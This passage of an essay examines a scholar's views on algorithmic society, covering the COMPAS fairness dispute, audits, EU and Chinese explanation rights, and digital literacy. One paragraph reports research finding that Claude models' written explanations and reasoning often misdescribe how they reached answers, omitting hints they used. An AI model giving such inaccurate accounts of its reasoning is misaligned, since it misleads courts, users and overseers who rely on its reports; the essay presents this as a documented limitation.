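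The findings about race, which Yu's slide on the study leaves out, caused most of the argument. Among people who did not reoffend, COMPAS had rated 45% of black defendants and 23% of white defendants as higher risk. Among those who did reoffend, it had rated 28% of black defendants and 48% of white defendants as low risk. The questionnaire did not ask about race, but it did ask, for example, whether a parent had gone to prison. Brennan told ProPublica that leaving out items that correlate with race, such as poverty and joblessness, would make the score less accurate.

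Northpointe, the company that made COMPAS, rejected the analysis. It argued that a score is fair if it means the same thing for everyone, and COMPAS did fairly well on this measure. Among defendants rated as higher risk, 63% of black defendants and 59% of white defendants reoffended.

Both sides' calculations were roughly correct. Within a year, Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan, and separately Alexandra Chouldechova, had proved that the two ideas of fairness conflict whenever the groups reoffend at different rates and prediction is imperfect. An invented example shows why. There are two groups of 100 people, and a risk score correctly flags 60% of the reoffenders in each.

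| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People who reoffend | 50 | 20 |
| Flagged, and reoffend | 30 | 12 |
| Flagged, but do not reoffend | 20 | 8 |
| Share of flagged people who reoffend | 60% | 60% |
| Share of non-reoffenders flagged | 40% (20 of 50) | 10% (8 of 80) |

A flag is equally likely to be correct in both groups, as Northpointe wanted, but a harmless person in group A is four times as likely to be flagged as one in group B. Suppose an engineer repairs this by flagging 20% of the harmless people in each group, which is 10 in A and 16 in B. Flags are then no longer equally accurate, because they are correct for 30 of the 40 people flagged in group A (75%) and 12 of the 28 flagged in group B (43%).

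The general relation is:

false positive rate = [p / (1 − p)] × [(1 − v) / v] × c

Here p is the share of the group that reoffends, v is the share of flagged people who reoffend, and c is the share of reoffenders whom the score flags. If v and c are the same for both groups but p differs, the false positive rates must differ too, unless the score produces no false positives. ProPublica's counts fit the formula. About 51% of the black defendants and 39% of the white defendants in its data reoffended.

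*ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) found an error in those rates. The reporters had applied their two-year cut-off to people who did not reoffend but not to those who did, which raised the overall reoffending rate from about 36% to 45%. The mistake hardly affected the racial gap in false alarms, because that gap is calculated only from people who did not reoffend. A deeper problem is that the data record arrests and charges, not crimes. If the police watch one neighbourhood more closely, its residents will appear to reoffend more often, and no formula applied afterwards can correct for this.

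The proof changes what we can expect Yu's remedies to achieve. Better engineering might reduce errors, but someone still has to decide which group should bear more of them. Under the rule of law, that should be a public decision with public reasons. In this case, a company made it privately, perhaps without realizing it.

### Accountability, audits and the right to data

Yu's first remedy is algorithmic accountability. In his slides, he defines it as making companies responsible for the results of their algorithms, and says it goes together with transparency about how the algorithms work. He cites a bill then before the US Congress that would have made large companies audit their systems for bias, but the bill did not pass.

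The link to transparency is less simple than the definition suggests. In "Trust But Verify", which Yu cites under "Policy and legal supervision", Deven Desai and Joshua Kroll argue that publishing a program's code is often not enough. One reason, from the theory of computation, is that no general method can work out what every possible program will do when it runs. Another is that the code of a learning system reveals little without the data that trained it. Engineers can, however, build a particular program so that others can check it.

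Publication is not always necessary, either. *Accountable Algorithms* (Kroll, Huey and colleagues, 2017) describes cryptographic methods that would let an agency commit to a rule in advance, keep it sealed, and later prove that it had applied the same rule to everyone. These methods also address a concern on Yu's list of causes, the "ephemeral existence of programs", because the version that decided a person's case may be gone by the time she appeals. But the proof would show only that the agency applied its rule consistently, not that the rule was just.

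Chinese scholars have gone further in arguing against transparency. Shen Weiwei (沈伟伟), in *算法透明原则的迷思* ("The myth of the algorithmic transparency principle"), argues that transparency is usually neither feasible nor necessary, and prefers to hold people accountable after the event. Ding (2022), in *On the Legal Regulation of Algorithms*, argues that disclosure may be technically impossible or meaningless to readers, that users may game a system they understand, and that companies may lose intellectual property. Ding would regulate case by case.

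Two of those difficulties deserve suspicion, because the people who raise them tend to benefit from secrecy. In *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem*, Cofone and Strandburg (2026) argue that claims about gaming and trade secrets can hide self-serving conduct by decision-makers, and they offer courts a way to test such claims and order limited disclosure. It is hard to see how a defendant could game his age or past convictions. Idaho has gone further for pretrial risk scores. *Five policy uses of algorithmic transparency and explainability* (2023) describes the state's 2019 law as imposing broad transparency on models and data. The law also stops toolmakers from using trade secrecy to withhold information from a defendant.

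Audits can partly check an algorithm without access to its inner workings. ProPublica audited COMPAS using only scores and court records, though it needed a strong open-records law to get them. German Marshall Fund's *AI Audit-Washing and Accountability* explains that audits let officials and journalists verify what companies claim about their algorithms. Audits can also make a bad system look respectable, which is the "audit-washing" of the title. Yu lists the "lack of auditing standards" among the problems of algorithmic society. The COMPAS dispute shows how much an audit's result depends on the standard used, since an auditor who chose Northpointe's measure would have passed a program that failed under ProPublica's.

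Yu's right to data follows the list of individual rights in the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law. Such rights put the burden of enforcement on individuals, who have the least time and information. Liu Xinyu, a Chinese lawyer, told Xinmin Weekly (2023) that when a customer who was overcharged for air tickets sues a platform and looks likely to win, the platform may offer five or even ten free tickets, and most people accept. That customer benefits, but no court rules on the algorithm and other customers are still overcharged. Regulators do not always correct this. *Data Privacy, Human Rights, and Algorithmic Opacity* uses Google's AI applications as a case study to argue that even the EU fails to enforce its data rules where algorithms are opaque, and proposes disclosure duties and protection for whistleblowers.

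### What the law now requires

European law has become more demanding since Yu's talk. In Austria, a mobile phone company refused a customer a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet. According to *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025), her credit score was good. An Austrian court found that Dun & Bradstreet had not given her "meaningful information about the logic involved", as the GDPR requires. A second court then asked the EU's highest court what such information must contain.

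According to *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union's summary of its judgment, the company must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that the customer can understand which of her data it used and how. It might tell her how far a change in her data would have changed the result. Handing over the algorithm is not enough. If the company claims a trade secret, it must show the information to a regulator or court, which then weighs the company's interests against the customer's. National law may not automatically put trade secrets first.

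This ruling gives Yu's complaint about black boxes a workable legal form because it ties explanation to the ability to challenge a decision. But a customer may learn that a higher income would have changed the outcome without learning why income should count so heavily. The procedure is also slow. The Austrian court sent its questions in February 2022 (*Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, 2025) and received an answer three years later.

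The GDPR also gives people a right, with exceptions, not to be subject to significant decisions that are fully automated. A company could try to avoid this rule by having an employee approve each score. The Court made this harder in its 2023 *SCHUFA* ruling, which treats the score itself as the decision when a lender draws strongly on it.

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act will add a right to an explanation for people harmed by a decision made using a high-risk AI system. Whoever used the system will have to explain its role and the main elements of the decision, even if a human made the final choice. The Act set a start date of August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying the rules on high-risk systems, on which Article 86 depends, to as late as December 2027.

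Article 24 of China's Personal Information Protection Law, in force since November 2021, requires automated decisions to be transparent and fair, and forbids unreasonable price differences such as those in the air-ticket problem. If a decision has a major effect on someone's rights and interests, that person may demand an explanation and refuse a decision made only by automated means. On paper, this provides much of what Yu's right to data calls for. It gives less protection when an official uses a score to judge someone, because the decision is then not purely automated.

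In his 2023 University of Macau interview, Yu said that explainable AI had "not yet reached maturity". Research from 2025 supports this for large language models. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, by Anthropic researchers, traced how a Claude model added 36 and 59. The model combined a rough estimate with a separate calculation of the last digit, but when the researchers asked how it got the answer, its explanation described the standard method of carrying the one. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, another Anthropic team added hints to questions. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet used a hint, its written reasoning mentioned the hint only about a quarter of the time. A language model's fluent explanation may therefore not describe how it reached its answer, and a court that accepted one as a statement of reasons could be worse off than a court that knew it had no reasons.

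However, immature science is a poor reason to disclose nothing. Cofone and Strandburg point out that even inscrutable algorithms allow some forms of disclosure. A bank can disclose what data it used, what it trained the model to predict and how often the model has been wrong. If nobody can explain a system well enough for a person to challenge it, an agency can also decline to use it.

### Literacy and the power to refuse

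Yu's concern with agency begins with inequality. One slide pairs resources with "ontological inequality", distribution with "teleological inequality" and alienation with "epistemological inequality", without explaining the terms. They plausibly mean that people are unequal in what they have, in how far the system serves their purposes and in what they can know. On that reading, Zilly was disadvantaged in all three ways. The company owned the formula, officials decided what to use it for, and he first heard of his score at the hearing where it led to his prison sentence.

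In his later account, Yu treats the digital divide as the resource problem growing over time. Technology companies gain enormous productivity from AI and skilled individuals gain better careers, while others lack the opportunity to catch up. Yu wants government and society to step in. Xu Qian (徐倩, 2022), who studied older people in China, argues that their disadvantage will not disappear as one generation replaces another and may grow as more of life moves online, which is a reason not to wait.

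Yu warns individuals against becoming "an irrelevant person". The phrase suggests someone whose account of himself no longer affects what happens to him. Zilly, who had turned to religion and was trying to give up drugs, complained that his score did not reflect this. "I just believe people do change," he told ProPublica.

In the slides, Yu also predicts that consumer rights "will be most significant human rights in the algorithmic age". The prediction has some basis, since most people encounter algorithms as customers, and Europe's clearest ruling on explanations came from a dispute over a phone contract. But the customer won under data protection law, which would have covered her even if she had bought nothing. A consumer's usual protection is the freedom to go elsewhere, which a defendant or a welfare claimant doesn't have. Human rights matter most to people in that position. Yu may be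 right about where most disputes will arise, but consumer rights would be a bad model for the most serious ones.

Yu's main answer is digital literacy. In 2019 he used the business consultancy Gartner's definition of data literacy: the ability to read, write and communicate data in context. By 2023 he had added an understanding of technology's effects on society, which makes literacy a civic skill as well as a professional one. He also says scholars have a duty to inform the public, so individuals do not have to teach themselves everything. Xu Ke and Cheng Hua (许可 and 程华, 2022) support a similar move from "algorithmic transparency" to "algorithmic literacy". But their survey of Chinese users found a gap between what people worry about and what they do, and more knowledge may not close it.

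Liu Xinyu described a client whose case tests whether literacy can protect someone who has no power to refuse. The client, a law student, posted videos of herself dancing, which usually drew a few hundred views. One video suddenly drew many times that number, along with obscene comments. She suspected that the platform had labelled it as sexually suggestive and sent it to users who wanted such material. She understood the technology well enough to form a theory, and she knew some law, but Liu and his colleagues still concluded that evidence of the platform's labels and logic would be very hard to get. Loomis lost even though his lawyer knew exactly what was wrong with a secret score.

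Literacy seems to help most when the person who has it also has power. ProPublica quotes Mark Boessenecker, a California judge who trains other judges to use risk scores. He warns them that a man who abuses a child every day may score low because he has a job, while a homeless drunk scores high. A defendant who knew this would still depend on the judge knowing it too. Xu Juan (徐娟, 2024) accordingly combines digital ability with institutional safeguards and open channels for legal remedy. *Why Algorithms Remain Unjust* (2024) goes further and blames lasting injustice on the power structures around algorithms, which remain in place when the software is redesigned. Yu names data monopoly as a cause, but none of the remedies in his talk would clearly break one up.

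He also wants people to cultivate the heart, meaning empathy and moral feeling, which he believes machines can never replicate. This is a strong claim for someone who calls himself a technological realist and says he judges technology by its present capabilities. His advice doesn't depend on that claim, because a sympathetic official is more likely to listen to the person being scored. But sympathy can affect the decision only if the law lets the official depart from the score.

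Yu concludes that algorithmic society may raise civilization and may also dehumanize it, and risk scores have given some support to both claims. In Virginia, judges using a different tool from COMPAS sent nearly half of the nonviolent offenders they assessed in 2014 to alternatives to prison. The growth of the state's prison population slowed sharply after 2005, though the tool may not have been the cause. In Wisconsin, a score contributed to Zilly receiving a longer prison sentence than the prosecutor had requested. Yu calls for scientists, companies, governments and individuals to reach a balance together, but he does not say how much weight a judge should give to a score when the defendant says he has changed.
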